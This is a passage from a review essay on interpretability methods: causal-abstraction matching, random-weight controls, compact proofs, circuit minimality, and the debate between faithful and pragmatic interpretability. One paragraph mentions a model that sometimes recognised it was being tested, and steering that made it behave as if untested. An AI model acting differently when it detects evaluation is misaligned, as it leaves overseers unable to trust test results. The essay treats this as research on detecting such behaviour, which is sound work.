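The second and third conditions matter most. Because the activations identify the input, a complex enough map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variables, and store them separately. After a swap, the reverse map can choose activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. Since the map itself can carry out the algorithm's computation, the match provides little evidence about how the network computes its answer.

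The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for indirect-object sentences that stores whether the giver was named first or second and then outputs the other name. They tried to match it to Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With an eight-layer non-linear map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. A linear map came close to 100% only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and the map's accuracy during training roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

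The researchers got these scores on new sentences that used the same names as the map's training sentences. When the test sentences had different names, accuracy was low. A model that had learned the algorithm could apply it to new names, so testing with new names reveals the false match.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) base their reply on generalization in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept the theorem, and even that such a network "implements" the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map gives researchers full control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether both pairs match or neither does, as opposed to only one matching. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing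 the results, the child should also succeed with pairs of arrows. An explanation that doesn't correctly predict anything about arrows fails to capture the child's ability.

They also note that Sutter and colleagues had trouble finding the maps in practice, even with multi-layer reversible networks. But this difficulty arose with only one of the three algorithms tested on the shape-matching task. For the other two, non-linear maps reached nearly perfect accuracy at every layer of the trained network. The difficulty of finding a map is therefore weak protection against false matches, and the test on new inputs is much stronger.

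Another possible safeguard is to keep the maps linear, on the grounds that later layers can easily use information stored that way. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a price in a different currency. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead, by combining features unrelated to the proposed variable into an imitation of it. In one test with a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Linearity reduces the risk, but researchers still have to check what the map has found.

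*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on networks with random weights. (Its title refers to a brain-scan study whose standard analysis found signs of emotion in a dead fish.) The resulting p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of random networks).

If 20 random networks all score lower than the trained one, *p* is 1/21, or 0.048. If they all match it, as the random Pythia models could with the most complex maps, *p* is 1. In one example, simple classifiers could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from every layer of BERT, an older language model. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

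This control detects explanations that would fit almost any network, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that fit only the trained network. In those cases, the paper recommends that researchers report every explanation that passes, not just the one their method happened to return.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judge an explanation by how much it helps to prove something about the model. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers turn the explanation into a program that reads the model's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. A good explanation gives a minimum close to the true accuracy with little computation.

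They tried this on one-layer attention-only transformers that pick the largest number in a list. The simplest proof runs the model on every list, which gives the exact accuracy, but the amount of computation grows quickly. With 64 possible numbers and four in each list, there are about 16.8 million lists. Someone who knows that attention favors larger numbers can cover many lists at once by checking how strongly the model favors each number over smaller ones. The researchers found that more understanding led to proofs that needed less computation, and that they could grade an explanation's faithfulness by how close its guarantee came to the true accuracy.

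This partly avoids the problem of rival explanations. If two explanations give equally good proofs, both guarantees hold, and we can rely on the model's accuracy without deciding which explanation is the real one. But the guarantees only cover accuracy, so they won't satisfy someone who wants to know how the model reaches its answers.

The main obstacle is that explanations are incomplete. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 logits, and the explanation omits four small effects, each of which could reduce the lead by up to 0.6. These effects may mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for a total loss of 2.4, so it can't guarantee the answer. Gross and colleagues call these omitted effects structureless errors. A language model has far more of them than a one-layer transformer. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for claims about the typical case. They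 also failed to shorten the part of the proof about what the attention head copies, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about their models from the proofs.

### Guarantees and the cost of searching

Hadad and colleagues search for circuits that provably match a network throughout a region of inputs, and they also prove several forms of minimality. These minimality results depend on what they call monotonicity, which means roughly that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. The XOR circuit with two canceling copies of *x*₁ lacks this property, which is why removing its parts one at a time was misleading. When the property holds, a search can remove components one at a time until removing any other would make the circuit fail, and the result is guaranteed to contain no smaller passing circuit.

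A circuit can be provably minimal without being unique. When two inputs feed an OR gate, the order of the search decides which one remains, and either resulting circuit could be proved minimal. *Certified Circuits* has a similar limit, because even if a circuit stays the same when the dataset changes slightly, other circuits can be equally good.

Finding every circuit that passes a test is usually infeasible. A model with *n* removable parts has 2*ⁿ* possible circuits, so even 100 parts give about 10³⁰. Méloux and colleagues cite work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, which found that such searches are computationally intractable in general. They suggest that this may set a fundamental limit on what interpretability can establish. Fast searches may still be possible on particular networks, and trained networks may be easier to search than the worst cases. But finding one good circuit with a practical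 search doesn't rule out a smaller or very different one.

### Faithful or useful?

If faithfulness tests can't always distinguish between explanations, another criterion may be needed. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, wrote in a later review of the method that faithful explanations of anything beyond toy models are infeasible. He recommended judging interpretability research by whether it helps with downstream tasks.

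Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar position in late 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team recommends that researchers pick a proxy task, a measurable problem that stands in for a real safety goal, and start with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, developing something more complex only if those fail. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet, which sometimes recognized that it was being tested. Simple steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's activations, worked better there than complex methods.

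Comparing a circuit with a simpler method on the same task gives a result that is easier to interpret than a faithfulness score. Causal scrubbing's developers struggled to interpret their own percentages. If prompting works as well as a circuit that took months to find, the circuit has added nothing for that task.

But success on a task can be as ambiguous as a faithfulness score. A steering vector might make a model behave as if it were not being tested, either by removing the model's representation of the test or by suppressing a later step that uses it. Both would look the same on the proxy task but could lead to different behavior on a new kind of test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a benchmark of usefulness needs random controls and uncertainty estimates as much as any other benchmark, since a method can also do well by chance.

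Méloux and colleagues describe an earlier dispute of the same kind. Critics warned that swapping part of a layer's activations could control a model by activating a pathway it doesn't normally use, in which case the explanation would misdescribe the mechanism. The method's defenders answered, among other things, that the explanation still allowed researchers to predict and control the model. That is a good answer for someone who wants to control the model, but it doesn't show that the explanation describes what the model does without intervention.

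Others defend understanding for its own sake. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the most important breakthroughs almost never have a known use in advance, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. This is a fair warning against funding only work with an obvious use, but these examples are famous because they succeeded, and much curiosity-driven research leads nowhere. The DeepMind team also allows exploration if researchers limit the time they spend on it and eventually check their findings on a proxy task. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* grants that slow, uncertain work on understanding is hard to argue for when safety problems seem urgent, but calls the alternative "quietly broken".

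The stronger argument for faithfulness is that people need explanations most where they can't test the model directly. A proxy task covers only the situations that someone thought to include, but an explanation of the mechanism can predict what happens elsewhere, as Gao and colleagues showed when they used their bracket circuit to predict that the model would fail on longer nested lists. Still, a high faithfulness score doesn't guarantee a useful prediction. The indirect-object circuit scored well on ordinary sentences, but a new kind of prompt, which repeated the receiver's name, revealed that the circuit overestimated the model's preference for the right name in such cases.
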